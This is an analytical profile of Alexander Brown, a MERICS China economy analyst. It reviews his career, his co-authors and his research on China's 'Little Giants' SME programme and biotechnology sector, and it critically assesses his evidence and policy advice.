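# Alexander Brown, China economy analyst at MERICS: career, research and public views

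## Education, career and role at MERICS

Alexander Brown is a Senior Analyst at the Mercator Institute for China Studies (MERICS), a think tank in Berlin. He works on China's industrial policy (government action to favour chosen industries, technologies or firms) and foreign economic policy (trade, investment and economic pressure on other countries). Since 2021 he has written, mostly with colleagues, about biotechnology, green hydrogen, medical equipment, China's support for small high-tech firms, and the state of the Chinese economy each quarter.

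### Education and career

According to MERICS's *Alexander Brown*, the German-language biography on the institute's website, Brown holds a bachelor's degree in politics and international relations from the University of Melbourne. His master's degree, from Peking University, focused on international political economy, the study of how governments and markets affect each other across borders. Before joining MERICS, he worked for APCO Worldwide, a communications consultancy, as an Associate Consultant and a Project Consultant in Frankfurt am Main and Beijing. The author note in the programme for the *Conference on the Chinese National Innovation and Techno-Industrial Eco-Systems* (2023), by MERICS and the University of California's Institute on Global Conflict and Cooperation (IGCC), gives the same history in nearly the same words, so it probably comes from the same text and adds little confirmation.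 Neither biography gives years for his degrees or jobs.

Neither gives a date for his arrival at MERICS, but bylines narrow it down. *MERICS China Industries Briefing*, a regular digest of new Chinese industrial policies, did not carry his byline in the issue covering February 2021 (Holzmann, Meinhardt and Sebastian, 2021). His earliest known publication for the institute is the issue covering April, published on 4 May 2021 (Brown, Meinhardt and Sebastian, 2021). Spring 2021 is therefore a fair guess, though he may well have started some weeks or months before his first byline.

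Brown's title changed from Analyst to Senior Analyst, presumably between May and November 2024. He is an analyst in the September 2023 conference programme and in a May 2024 copy of MERICS's *Industrial Policy and Technology* page, but a Senior Analyst in a November 2024 copy of its *Trade and Investment* page. MERICS does not date its staff lists, so the 2024 dates are those of the stored copies. He still had the senior title on MERICS's *Experts* page in June 2026 and on a later version of the *Industrial Policy and Technology* page, where the newest entry is from 31 July 2026.

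### MERICS and the sanctions of 2021

Stiftung Mercator, a private foundation in Essen, set up MERICS in 2013 and funds it. The institute is a non-profit company that publishes most of its reports openly and runs a membership programme for organisations that want advice on China. Members receive some of the material in Brown's field directly, such as a closed briefing on 27 January 2026 on the economic figures for the last quarter of 2025, according to MERICS's *Industrial Policy and Technology* page.

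Brown's first byline appeared six weeks after China sanctioned MERICS. On 22 March 2021, the European Union sanctioned four Chinese officials and a security body over human rights abuses in China's far-western region of Xinjiang. China's foreign ministry sanctioned ten Europeans and four institutions, including MERICS, the same day, accusing them of harming China's sovereignty and spreading disinformation. The ministry barred the ten people and their families from entering mainland China, Hong Kong and Macao, and restricted the institutions' dealings with China.

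The sanctions are a serious handicap for a China think tank because they make fieldwork and official contacts much harder. Brown's main studies draw largely on company data, policy documents and official statistics, all of which an analyst can read in Berlin. Outsiders can't tell whether the sanctions pushed him towards that kind of evidence, and he would probably have used much of it anyway.

The timing also mattered in Germany. Barkin (2021), in *Rethinking German policy towards China*, described a country changing its mind about its largest trading partner. Germans had long seen China mainly as a lucrative market, but they now worried about depending on it and about Beijing becoming more authoritarian at home and more assertive abroad. Much of what Brown has published since then addresses those worries, covering which industries Beijing is backing, how well the backing works, and what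 European competitors should expect.

### The policies he studies

China's industrial policy is unusual in its scale and in the number of officials involved, since provinces and cities run their own programmes alongside the central ones. Its tools include subsidies, tax breaks, cheap credit, public purchasing and state-backed investment funds.

Made in China 2025 is the best-known example abroad. Beijing published the strategy in 2015 to upgrade ten manufacturing sectors, including chips, robots and medical equipment. Foreign governments objected to it as a plan to displace their companies. Chinese officials later mostly stopped using the name in public, but the policy continued. In June 2025, Brown and Max J. Zenglein, then MERICS's chief economist, looked back on the strategy in a comment titled "Beyond Made in China 2025". They wrote of a dream of "broad-based industrial greatness", a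 wider ambition than upgrading ten sectors.

A Five-Year Plan is China's central statement of economic and social goals. The 14th covered 2021 to 2025 and the 15th covers 2026 to 2030. The central plan is fairly general, so analysts of industrial policy find much of the usable detail in the plans that ministries then write for their own fields. Brown and Sebastian (2021) covered one of these ministry plans in the August issue of *MERICS China Industries Briefing*. The Commerce Ministry's five-year plan called for more diversified trade. The same issue covered state support for "little giants", the specialised small firms that later became Brown's main subject.

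The lead item in Brown's first briefing, MERICS's *Smart manufacturing + Hainan Free Trade Port + Battery storage*, covers the industry ministry's draft plan for smart manufacturing, roughly the use of connected machines and software to run factories. The plan included targets for self-reliance, Beijing's aim of replacing foreign technology and components with domestic ones. Within five years, the ministry wanted domestic production to meet 70 percent of China's demand for the equipment and 50 percent of its demand for the software. European suppliers can use these targets to estimate roughly how much of the market Beijing means to leave for imports. The targets concern where the goods are made, so a foreign company's output from a plant in China might in principle count towards them, but its exports to China would not.

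### Who covers what

MERICS's expert pages list Brown's subjects as industrial policy and foreign economic policy. Several of his colleagues also write about Chinese technology and industry, and readers can easily credit him with their work. Rebecca Arcesati covers artificial intelligence and digital policy, and Wendy Chang covers artificial intelligence and China's technology companies. Antonia Hmaidi covers semiconductors, hacking and the geopolitics of technology. Jeroen Groenewegen-Lau covers emerging industries, research collaboration and technology transfer. MERICS's *Digital China* page does not list Brown among its experts.

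The division of subjects holds for the big reports. Chang, Arcesati and Hmaidi wrote the institute's July 2025 study of self-reliance in AI, and Chang and Arcesati wrote the April 2026 report on AI-driven robots with Altynay Junusova, who otherwise covers space and quantum technology. Brown co-wrote neither. The division is looser in the industries briefing, where he shared bylines with Arcesati on an issue that covered basic materials and autonomous shipping (October 2022), with Chang on one that covered humanoid robots (December 2023) and with Hmaidi on one that covered car chips (February 2024). Jacob Gunter, a head of program, and Andreas Mischer, an analyst who also follows the car industry and foreign investment, cover industrial policy as well.

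The briefing has been the steady part of his job. Brown signed 32 of the 33 issues that MERICS lists under industrial policy between July 2021 and December 2024. The series then slowed to an issue every two or three months, and he missed two in the first half of 2025, but his name is on the May 2026 issue, which covered climate goals for officials, textiles and alcohol. The work is routine and mostly of interest only to people in the industries concerned, but through it he has read new Chinese policy documents, sector by sector, for five years. Two of his larger subjects, the little giants and medical equipment, appeared in the briefing well before he co-wrote reports on them.

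### Co-authors

Brown co-wrote nearly all of his longer studies, so it is seldom clear which findings or arguments are his. The clearest exception is an April 2024 report on small firms in China's technology drive, which he wrote alone. He is also the sole author of some short comments, including one on overinvestment in solar manufacturing (December 2024) and one on the wind turbine maker Ming Yang's plans for Europe (December 2025).

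Gregor Sebastian, who now publishes as Gregor Williams, was Brown's most frequent co-author in the early years. The two wrote the industries briefing together from 2021 to 2023, often on their own. They wrote the 2023 report on the Little Giants with François Chimits, and the three were scheduled to present it at the Berlin conference in September 2023, where Barry Naughton, an economist at the University of California San Diego and an authority on the Chinese economy, was the discussant. Chimits had been a macro-finance analyst at the French embassy in Beijing and then deputy head of the trade policy department in the French economy ministry.

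Groenewegen-Lau worked with the three of them and Gunter on a November 2023 report about state support for medical technology, and he and Brown wrote the April 2025 report on biotechnology. Groenewegen-Lau spent more than ten years in China, worked at a research company in Beijing and has a doctorate on Chinese popular music. Nis Grünberg, a lead analyst, wrote with Brown about green hydrogen.

Work on foreign economic policy has come from larger and more changeable groups, most of them with Zenglein. MERICS's *Trade and Investment* page has four reports of this kind with Brown's name on them:

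- In October 2021 he, Gunter and Zenglein wrote about China's changing approach to globalisation.
- In August 2022 he, Zenglein and Aya Adachi wrote about economic coercion, the use of trade or market access to punish a foreign government or company, and how to manage it.
- In June 2024 MERICS and Rhodium Group, a research firm, published their yearly count of Chinese direct investment in Europe, with Brown among five authors. Investment had fallen to its lowest level in a decade, and Hungary had become the main destination.
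- In April 2025 he was one of six authors of a report on overcapacity, the problem of factories that can make far more than their home market will buy.

Mischer has been Brown's usual co-author since September 2024, when they began sharing the byline on the briefing. That December, they called German carmakers' commitment to China "a risky bet" in the title of a comment. In July 2026, they published a report on the 15th Five-Year Plan.

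A change of staff partly explains this. Zenglein and Chimits were both on MERICS's *Experts* page in February 2025, but neither was by June 2026. They had regularly written the quarterly economic reviews, which Brown had co-written since January 2022, usually listed last of three or four names. He and Mischer took over the reviews in July 2025, and Brown wrote the main articles on the last quarter of 2025 and the first quarter of 2026 by himself. So he began leading work on China's economy, as opposed to industrial policy, fairly recently.

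### Podcasts, video and articles for other outlets

MERICS offers its experts to journalists as commentators, panelists and op-ed authors. The appearances below all come from the institute's dated lists, so none of them belongs to another Alexander Brown.

| Date | Outlet | Subject | With |
|---|---|---|---|
| 24 January 2022 | IGBCE (article) | The 14th Five-Year Plan and what it means for Germany and Europe | Zenglein, Sebastian |
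| 23 September 2022 | MERICS Podcast | China's use of economic pressure | Adachi |
| 17 January 2023 | MERICS video | Industrial policy and hydrogen | – |
| 7 July 2023 | MERICS Podcast | Chinese advances in rail, sea and air transport | Sebastian |
| 24 November 2023 | Manager Magazin (article) | How China fosters high-tech small firms | Chimits, Sebastian |
| 9 February 2024 | MERICS Podcast | The rise of those firms | Chimits |
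| 6 June 2024 | MERICS Podcast | Chinese investment in Hungary | Sebastian |
| 18 August 2025 | MERICS Podcast | China's rise in biotechnology | Groenewegen-Lau |

Most of these accompany a report published shortly before or on the same day. In the February 2024 MERICS episode *The rise of China's high-tech SMEs, with Alexander Brown and François Chimits*, Christine Krüger interviewed the two about their two 2023 reports, on the Little Giants and on medical technology, and asked what the policies meant for foreign companies. The short MERICS film *Alexander Brown on how industrial policy adds momentum to China's push* covered the hydrogen report. In it, Brown argued that Beijing wanted state support to do for green hydrogen what it had already done for solar panels and batteries.

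The two outside articles went to German readers with a direct stake in the subject. IGBCE is the trade union for mining, chemicals and energy, and its members work in some of the industries most exposed to Chinese competition. The readers of Manager Magazin, a business monthly, include people who run the mid-sized German manufacturers that Brown, Chimits and Sebastian expected the Little Giants to challenge. Seven weeks after the magazine article, the three explicitly compared the Little Giants with Europe's "Hidden Champions", little-known companies that lead the world in a narrow product, in a MERICS comment.

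## A study of individual firms: China's "Little Giants"

Brown's most detailed work on individual companies is about the "Little Giants", specialised high-tech small and medium-sized enterprises (SMEs) that China's central government certifies and supports for three years at a time. In Chinese industry, an SME has fewer than 1,000 employees or annual revenue below CNY 400 million. Brown wrote an article about the programme in February 2022, a report with Chimits and Sebastian in August 2023, and a solo policy brief for the University of California's IGCC in April 2024.

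### From the first article to the "accelerator state"

Brown's 2022 article *China relies on "little giants" and foreign partners to plug stubborn technology* was sceptical and gave China no better than a C for its progress on Made in China 2025. By 2020 the country had 246 robots per 10,000 workers and ranked ninth in the world, up from 25th five years earlier. Yet Chinese brands had held only about a quarter of the home market for industrial robots for eight years, because foreign companies still made most of the core components.

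Beijing hoped that the Little Giants would fill such gaps. There were 4,762 of them by then, and Brown thought they looked like the right kind of company. More than half spent over CNY 10 million a year on research and development (R&D), and over 60 percent worked on core components, materials or processes. But he expected most to lack the scale, experience and customers to catch up with foreign leaders, and the share of bad investments to rise as the programme grew. He thought research partnerships with foreign companies would get China further.

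In the 2023 report, Brown, Chimits and Sebastian gave the name "accelerator state" to the wider system, in which officials identify promising high-tech SMEs and try to speed up their growth. *The Accelerator State* (Brown, 2024) compares it to an Olympic squad, with the government holding trials and coaching the winners. Chinese industrial policy had traditionally favoured large projects and national champions, so it was new to focus on small firms and to enlist banks, investors, universities and big companies to help them.

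### Tiers, criteria and reviews

The system has four tiers. Provinces certify Innovative SMEs and Specialized SMEs, and the central government picks Little Giants from among the Specialized SMEs. A Manufacturing Champion is a leading company in a particular product, and it may have outgrown SME status by the time it gets the title. The targets and 2023 counts below come from Brown's brief. The later counts come from the official explanation of the revised SME rules (2026), published by the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology, which runs the programme.

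| Tier | Target for 2025 | Count in 2023 | Count at end of 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Innovative SME | 1,000,000 | – | over 600,000 |
| Specialized SME | 100,000 | 98,000 | over 140,000 |
| Little Giant | 10,000 | over 12,000 | 17,600 |
| Manufacturing Champion | 1,000 | 1,200 | – |

The ministry exceeded its target for Little Giants by three-quarters but fell far short of its target for the bottom tier, even though its count there includes a second category of technology firms. In 2023, 268 of the 1,200 Manufacturing Champions had moved up from Little Giant status, as had almost 40 percent of those in the latest batches.

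The criteria have changed several times. In 2018, according to The Diplomat's *China Is Betting Big on Its 'Little Giants'*, the ministry wanted firms with annual revenue of CNY 100 million to 400 million, profit growth of at least 10 percent, more than 15 percent of staff in R&D or innovation, and a minimum number of patents. Brown adds that a firm has to work in a Made in China 2025 sector or help to replace imports.

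After three years a firm must apply to keep the title, and Brown infers from this that it has to stay competitive. However, a company that has stopped growing can keep its title if it meets the other standards. New applicants need average revenue growth of at least 5 percent over two years, but the Shanghai economy and informatization commission (2025) waived this requirement for firms under review, and the ministry's application form for the eighth batch of Little Giants, used in 2026, has the same exemption.

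### How the support reaches firms

Direct subsidies are the most visible form of support, but the central government's share is modest. Beijing committed CNY 10 billion for the years to 2025. Brown described this in 2022 as money for 10,000 firms, as did Chen (2022) in *Little Giants, Big Expectations*, published in The Wire China. The Diplomat describes it as money for 1,000. ORCA's *Big Strides of China's Little Giants* puts the grant at CNY 6 million per selected firm over three years. At that rate the money would cover about 1,700 firms, so most Little Giants have probably received none of it, though provinces and cities may have paid them something.

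Finance from other sources matters more. State-owned banks lend to certified firms at low interest, and some have set up special departments for them. Government guidance funds, which steer public and private capital to priority industries, buy stakes in young companies and can wait a long time for a return.

Regulators have also made it easier for innovative SMEs to sell shares to the public. Little Giants accounted for 40 percent of new listings in Shanghai, Shenzhen and Beijing in 2022. Guizhou Anda, a Little Giant that makes battery materials, raised CNY 650 million when it listed in 2023, according to MERICS's *China's "Little Giants" turn up the heat on Europe's Hidden Champions*. The prospect of a listing encourages private investors to buy in early. Brown argues that the surge in listings shows that China's mix of state and market works. But the surge is poor evidence of the companies'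 quality, because regulators had rewritten the rules to favour them.

Some of the help isn't financial. Universities provide research support, staff and spin-off companies, and intellectual property courts give certified firms preferential treatment. Officials press large companies, especially state-owned ones, to buy from local SMEs. This pressure may help a new parts maker more than a grant would, since a factory otherwise has little reason to risk its production line on an untried supplier.

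### Leaderdrive

Brown's example of success is Leaderdrive, which makes harmonic reducers, the compact gears in a robot's joints. It became a Little Giant in 2019 and a Manufacturing Champion in 2020, and in 2021 it ranked second in the Chinese market for its product. Brown used annual reports, industry reporting and a financial database to trace where its support came from:

- Government subsidies came to CNY 14 million in 2022.
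- Short-term and long-term bank loans came to CNY 310 million in the same year.
- Its listing on the STAR Market, the Shanghai exchange's board for technology companies, raised CNY 1.1 billion.
- A guidance fund for advanced manufacturing owned 4.96 percent of its shares.
- Harbin Institute of Technology, Shanghai Jiao Tong University and Southeast University supported its R&D.
- Its key customers included the robot makers Estun, Siasun, Huashu and Shanghai STEP Electric.

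The subsidies are tiny next to the loans and the share sale. But Leaderdrive has to repay its loans, and its shareholders expect a return, so the state's help in those two items is only the money that commercial lenders and investors would have refused to provide. Brown doesn't estimate that amount. Leaderdrive reached the top tier a year after certification, so it was presumably strong already, which suggests that the ministry recognized the company's strength more than it created it.

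### The test on 44 robotics firms

Brown also looked more broadly at 44 robotics firms from the first two batches of Little Giants. Between 2016 and 2021, they received state-linked financing worth about 13.7 percent of their revenue each year, through subsidies, equity from state-guided investors and debt at below-market rates. Brown writes in his summary that the analysis "proves that selected firms are indeed benefiting from enhanced financing".

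That claim is too strong. "Enhanced" financing means more than the firms would have had without the Little Giant title, but Brown gives no figures for robotics firms that lacked it. Robotics was itself a priority sector, so robot makers without the title probably got subsidies and cheap loans too.

The six-year period is also a problem, because at least three of those years came before any company could have held the title. Fan (2026) writes in *How 'little giants' help China defend its manufacturing dominance* that the ministry announced the programme in November 2018. It began choosing firms in May 2019, and the second batch had to wait even longer. Yearly figures could have shown whether there was a jump after certification, which would at least be suggestive, but Brown gives only the average.

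The amount of support also depends on whether Brown counted whole loans or only the interest saved, which he doesn't explain in the brief. A firm that borrows CNY 100 million at one percentage point below the market rate saves CNY 1 million a year, so counting the whole loan would make the support look a hundred times larger.

In *Firm Performance and State Innovation Funding*, a study of Innofund, an earlier Chinese scheme for small technology firms, Wang, Li and Furman (2017) warned that it is hard to separate the effect of support from the effect of choosing good firms in the first place. Brown cites the paper, but for its evidence of flawed selection. Because Little Giants are named in yearly batches, researchers can partly get around this problem by comparing firms that got the title early with similar ones that got it later or never. Chinese economists have done this and report gains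 in innovation among certified construction firms and among the business partners of certified companies. The title may well help, but the evidence from the 44 firms can't show whether it does.

### Who gets chosen

The sample is more useful for checking whether the programme selected suitable firms. Brown judged that about one firm in four fell short of its standards or contradicted its purpose.

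| Problem | Firms | Share of the 44 |
|---|---|---|
| Too large, by both revenue and employees | 2 | 5% |
| Weak economic performance | 2 | 5% |
| Fully owned by a larger company | 9 | 20% |

These rows add up to 13 firms, or 30 percent, whereas one in four would be 11. Brown refers to "another two" weak performers, so no firm is both too large and weak, but a subsidiary could also be one or the other. Most likely, two of the nine subsidiaries also had one of the other problems, which would bring the total to 11, though he may have rounded loosely. The true number is between 9 and 13.

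The bigger question is whether to count subsidiaries. Without them, at most four of the 44 firms fail, and the ministry openly allows exceptions for companies that do particularly well on other criteria. Brown objects that the programme is meant to help small, independent innovators, while the parent companies include Siasun and Shanghai STEP Electric, two of China's leading robot makers. This is a fair criticism of the policy, but he cites no rule that bars subsidiaries. He also lists Siasun and Shanghai STEP as customers of Leaderdrive, so the same large companies support the system as buyers and benefit from it as owners.

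Brown suggests that the lapses may occur because there are too few good candidates, because local governments use the scheme for their own priorities, or because personal connections influence the results. In his conclusion he goes further and writes that some firms appear to be "gaming the system" through connections with local officials and large industry. His data establish the ties to large industry, but he offers no direct evidence of improper ties to officials.

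A more systematic comparison supports his doubts about selection. García-Herrero and Krystyanczuk (2024), in *How Does China Conduct Industrial Policy*, checked certified companies against four official criteria and compared them with other firms. Most of the certified companies did not meet the requirement to concentrate their business in the relevant sector, and their revenue and debt were similar to those of companies outside the programme. Only the most recent batches had notably higher R&D intensity, which suggests that selection has improved since the two early batches that Brown sampled.

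The ministry tightened the rules again from 1 April 2026. A Little Giant now needs revenue of at least CNY 50 million, R&D spending of at least CNY 12 million over two years, and four patents or similar rights, up from two. Other changes address faults that Brown had described, though there is no sign that his work prompted them. Provinces can no longer award 15 points on their own criteria when certifying Specialized SMEs, and regions whose firms score badly may have to nominate fewer candidates. On its application form, the ministry asks about controlling ties to existing Little Giants and about companies in the same group that make similar products and hold or seek the title, but the form doesn't list such ties as grounds for rejection.

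Firms also need at least 60 points on a new quality score. When the ministry tested the score on the 2025 applicants, over 95 percent of those it had rejected scored below 60, and nearly 95 percent of those it had approved scored above. The test shows only that the score agrees with the ministry's reviewers, whose reliability had been in doubt, though the ministry treats it as proof that the score is sound.

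### The German model and the advice to Europe

Chinese policymakers took inspiration from Germany's Mittelstand, the mid-sized firms that dominate niche markets, often worldwide. Brown told Chen in 2022 that no government programme created the Mittelstand and that the word simply describes what the German economy looks like. Many of its companies spent decades learning to do one thing very well, and German officials never selected them for support. In the same interview, Brown called the Chinese selection criteria reasonably sound. His later findings on individual firms don't contradict that judgement, which was about the rules on paper.

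The other people Chen interviewed disagreed about whether officials can pick such companies. Gary Rieschel, a venture capitalist, had low expectations. Angela Zhang, a legal scholar at the University of Hong Kong, thought that spreading support across thousands of firms and letting them compete was a good way to select, and probably cheaper than betting heavily on a few. On her view, some bad choices are a normal part of experimenting, and Brown's figure of one in four would not be alarming if the weak firms later lose their support. That makes the three-year review more important than the first selection.

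When Brown, Chimits and Sebastian wrote about the programme for Manager Magazin in November 2023, the emphasis had moved from China's weaknesses to Europe's. In the English version on the MERICS website, they valued the EU's exports to China at EUR 230 billion and warned that Chinese competitors could threaten about 40 percent of them. That would be roughly EUR 92 billion. They didn't show how they reached the percentage, which is better read as a measure of exposure than as a forecast of losses. They saw less risk for European companies that manufacture in China, though competition there was growing too.

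In his 2024 brief, Brown advises foreign companies to invest more in innovation and digitalisation, and governments to keep in close touch with their businesses in China so that they notice unfair practices early. He also suggests that the EU consider attaching a "government-backed" label to relevant Chinese SMEs, to help it fend off subsidised products and companies. The label would be easy to apply because the ministry publishes the names of the Little Giants, but it would cover firms with very different amounts of support, including some with hardly any. It therefore makes much more sense as a reason for investigators to look at a company's accounts than as a finding that the company has had unfair help.

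Brown also thinks the programme could hurt China. It covers so many industries that success in all of them is unlikely, and it leaves out consumer services such as entertainment and education, which drove much of the country's recent growth. If officials choose badly, banks and investors who follow their lead will put money into large parent companies or weak firms. But he adds that money that would otherwise have gone to big companies may do more good in small ones.

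Older research on Chinese subsidies gives this warning some support. *Picking Winners?* (Branstetter, Li and Ren, 2022) found that between 2007 and 2018 subsidies tended to go to less productive firms and did not raise their productivity. *Do Innovation Subsidies Make Chinese Firms More Innovative?* (Cheng, Fan and colleagues, 2019) found that political connections helped firms get innovation subsidies. The recipients obtained more patents in China, but they were no more productive or profitable than other firms. Neither study tests the Little Giants programme, which is newer and relies more on loans and share sales.

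### How certified firms have performed

Fan, at the University of Cambridge, judges the programme more favourably. He credits it with strengthening China's supply chains and recommends that other governments build the capacity to run similarly detailed and consistent programmes. More than 90 percent of Little Giants supply leading manufacturers in China or abroad, according to official statistics he cites. He also points to photoresist, a light-sensitive material used to make chips, which was on a 2018 government list of technologies where China depended on foreigners. By 2024 there were 35 Little Giants in the field, with average R&D spending of CNY 127 million and average revenue of CNY 1.9 billion.

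Those numbers partly support Brown's view. Average revenue of CNY 1.9 billion is nearly five times the SME threshold. A few big companies may be pulling up the average, and a firm with fewer than 1,000 employees counts as an SME whatever its revenue. Even so, the example is better evidence about well-established companies than about small ones that the state helped to grow.

The Diplomat gives an example of import substitution. Guangxi Crystal Union mass-produces indium tin oxide, a coating for smartphone screens, and China's imports of the material fell by 22 percent in 2023, from $53.5 million to $41.5 million. The drop fits the programme's purpose, but a single year's fall in value could also reflect lower prices or weaker demand for phones.

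Little Giants perform well according to official figures. In November 2025, the State Council of China published data from the industry ministry showing that Little Giants made up 3.5 percent of China's larger industrial SMEs but earned 9.6 percent of the group's revenue and 13.7 percent of its profits. (The match with Brown's 13.7 percent is a coincidence.) The average Little Giant therefore had nearly three times the revenue of the average firm in the group, and a profit margin about 40 percent higher. Little Giants' sales grew 2.1 percentage points faster than the national average in 2024, according to the State Taxation Administration's *Tax Data* (2025).

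None of this isolates the programme's effect, because the ministry selects firms for their size, growth and market share. In a June 2026 newspaper commentary, *How foreign investors should view China's 'little giants' scheme*, Yan cites the same revenue and profit figures but warns investors that the label proves nothing about a company's commercial success, product quality or financial health.

Beijing now plans to expand the programme more slowly. It wants 22,000 Little Giants by 2030, according to *China targets 22,000 'little giant' firms by 2030 in SME push* (Cheng, 2026). That is 4,400 more than at the end of 2025, compared with an increase of more than 12,000 in the previous five years. Slower expansion and higher entry standards have made the decline in quality that Brown predicted in 2022 less likely.

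## Studies of whole sectors: biotechnology, hydrogen and medical technology

Brown has also written about whole industries. He traces each sector from government plans and research budgets, through papers, patents and companies, to sales in China and abroad. He and his co-authors look for the point where progress slows, then ask what European governments and companies should do about it.

The fullest example is *Lab leader, market ascender*, a report on biotechnology by Brown and Groenewegen-Lau (2025). MERICS published it in April 2025 as part of a three-year critical technologies project funded by Germany's research ministry, and updated it in February 2026. Biotechnology ranges from cancer drugs to biofuels, but biopharma, meaning vaccines, antibodies, cell therapies and other medicines from biological sources, made up CNY 1,100 billion of a Chinese industry worth about CNY 1,500 billion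 in 2023.

### Biotechnology: research ahead of the home market

The report's thesis is that Chinese laboratories and start-ups now do more advanced work than Chinese hospitals, factories and farms will pay for. The best companies therefore need foreign customers and investors, and losing them could leave the sector stuck making cheaper, simpler products.

Beijing has promoted biotechnology since the mid-2000s. Brown and his co-author estimated public funding for biotechnology research at CNY 20 billion or more in 2023, but part of that figure is a guess. They traced CNY 8.5 billion to the national fund for basic research and assumed that a second large programme had spent about as much. They had no budget figures for the state's "megaprojects" in brain science, seeds and health.

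In 2016, China overtook both the United States and the EU in the number of biotech papers among the most cited 10 percent. By 2022, it published three to four times as many of these papers as Europe.

| Measure | China | Europe | US |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biotech PCT patents, 2023 | 1,918 | 1,369 (EU only) | 3,721 |
| Share of global biotech market, 2024 | 4.8% | 31% | 35% |
| Share of global drug sales, 2023 | 7.5% | 23% | 53% (with Canada) |
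| Share of global biomanufacturing market | 11% | 31% | 36% |

A PCT patent is an application under the Patent Cooperation Treaty, which lets an inventor seek protection in many countries through one filing. It costs more than a domestic application, which filters out many inventions of only local value. An application doesn't show that any country granted the patent or that anybody used the invention. China's count rose from 119 in 2010 to 1,918 in 2023, 40 percent above the EU's but about half the American one.

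The EU figure also leaves out Switzerland and Britain, where Roche, Novartis and AstraZeneca have their headquarters. The report lists these companies as European when it compares research budgets. The patent count therefore supports the claim that China has passed the EU more strongly than the claim that it has passed Europe.

The 4.8 percent comes from Grand View Research, a market research firm whose estimates appear to measure sales by the country where they take place. If so, a Chinese drug sold in Boston counts toward the American share. The figure would then fit the claim that China's home market is small, but Brown and Groenewegen-Lau use it to show that the industry has made only modest progress, which is a different claim.

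### Why China's share of clinical trials is both 29 and 18 percent

The MERICS report gives two correct figures for China's share of the world's clinical trials in 2023. China had 29 percent of all trials that began that year and 18 percent of commercial trials, which companies sponsor. Both figures come from *Assessing the clinical trial ecosystem in Europe* (2024), which the health-data company IQVIA prepared for EFPIA, the European drug industry's association. EFPIA's statement on the study, *60,000 fewer clinical trial places for Europeans*, gives only the commercial share. The two figures are easy to confuse in the MERICS report because its text refers readers to a chart of all trials for the 18 percent.

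The two figures differ because universities, hospitals and other non-commercial sponsors ran 77 percent of China's trials, compared with about half in the European Economic Area (the EU, Norway, Iceland and Liechtenstein). Commercial trials are the better guide to the drug industry, and their number has also grown fast, from 727 in 2018 to 1,412 in 2023.

Neither figure is strong evidence of success abroad. According to IQVIA, trials run only in China accounted for most of the growth, and late-stage trials there are often meant to support local or regional approval. The comparison with Europe also needs care, because the 16 percent of all trials that Brown and his co-author attribute to Europe seems to combine 9 percent for the European Economic Area with 7 percent for the rest of the continent, including Russia.

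### Price cuts and foreign buyers

The report attributes much of the weak demand to the government's health policy. China's population is ageing and the government wants to hold down medical spending, so officials bargain hard over price before adding a drug to the list that public insurance covers. Between 2019 and 2024, the average price cut for new drugs added to the list was 50 to 65 percent.

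These percentages measure the discount, not the loss of income, since a company that halves its price but reaches three times as many patients earns more than before. IQVIA names the expansion of the insurance list as one possible reason for the growth of trials in China. Better evidence of a small home market is therefore that China accounts for 7.5 percent of global drug sales but has more than a sixth of the world's people.

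Venture capital for the sector had also fallen since 2021, and pharmaceutical and biology shares lost 13 percent in 2024 while China's leading 300 stocks gained about 15 percent. Top Chinese biopharma firms spent about 10 percent of their revenue on research, half the rate of their Western competitors. Hengrui, one of the largest, spent USD 700 million, compared with almost USD 15 billion at Roche. In November 2024, the magazine Caixin quoted an unnamed industry insider asking for a market rather than subsidies.

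Many firms have turned to out-licensing, which means selling another company the rights to develop or market a drug. The seller gets an upfront payment, further payments if the drug reaches agreed milestones, and often a royalty on sales. The buyer pays for the expensive late trials and deals with foreign regulators. Legend Biotech used this approach to develop Carvykti, a treatment for a bone marrow cancer. Johnson & Johnson paid it USD 350 million in 2017 and another USD 200 million over the following years. The drug's sales reached USD 900 million in 2024.

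The thesis fits biopharma best. In biomanufacturing, which uses microbes and enzymes to make chemicals and materials, the obstacle is cost. China's chemical industry competes on price, and many basic chemicals are two or three times as expensive to make biologically. Chinese scientists nonetheless wrote 61 percent of the most-cited papers in synthetic biology, the science behind biomanufacturing.

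Genomics is close to a counterexample, because the home market did produce a champion. BGI Group began as a research institute in 1999 and bought 128 gene sequencers from the American market leader Illumina in 2010, with a CNY 10 billion loan from a state bank. It now makes its own machines through its subsidiary MGI, which had 47 percent of the Chinese market in 2024. Illumina's share had dropped from 59 percent to 26.5 percent in four years, and Beijing banned the company from exporting to China in February 2025. MGI had made little headway abroad, and Illumina still held about 90 percent of the American and European markets.

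### The case for selective collaboration

Brown and Groenewegen-Lau conclude that Europe gains from the present arrangement and should broadly keep it. Chinese state support lowers the cost and risk of finding new drugs, and European companies can buy the results. Many of these companies need new products because patents on important medicines expire by 2030. Patients benefit too, and the authors see more room for cooperation in this field than in some other critical technologies.

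Their conditions are that Europe screen investments, secure its supply of essential medicines and reconsider how it shares health data, since Beijing treats such data as a national resource and restricts its export. They also say Europe should spend more on turning its own research into products. The risk to medicine supplies is concrete, since China supplied about 79 percent of the EU's imports of antibiotic ingredients by volume in 2021.

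One security objection is that partners might use shared research for military or surveillance purposes. Two Danish universities ended their cooperation with BGI in 2024 after Denmark's intelligence services warned of such uses. The report's selective approach can address this, because a government can block work on genetic data and still allow a licence for a cancer drug.

The paper has a weaker answer to the objection that paying Chinese firms is itself the problem. John Moolenaar, who chairs the US House committee on the Chinese Communist Party (CCP), made this argument in October 2026, saying that American companies should not build up China's biotech industry while laboratories at home stand empty (Select Committee on the CCP, *Moolenaar*, 2026). On this view, every successful licence pays for a future competitor, however harmless the drug. Brown and his co-author accept that Chinese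 firms are moving up the value chain and that more outsourcing could speed Europe's industrial decline. But they give no rule for deciding which deals Europe should refuse, so "selective" could mean almost anything from a few exclusions to a broad ban.

### Dependence on foreign markets since the report

Chinese companies have sold far more drug rights abroad since the report came out. Deals in the first half of 2026 were worth nearly USD 110 billion, compared with USD 135.7 billion in all of 2025, according to Yicai's *China's Outbound Licensing of Innovative Drugs in First Half* (2026). Xinhua's Korean-language service (2026), citing the drug regulator's figures, reported that the total had passed USD 120 billion by mid-September, 36 percent more than a year earlier.

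The pace apparently slowed over the summer, though a single deal can distort these totals. One AstraZeneca deal for an experimental weight-loss drug was worth up to USD 18.5 billion, according to The Financial Express (2026).

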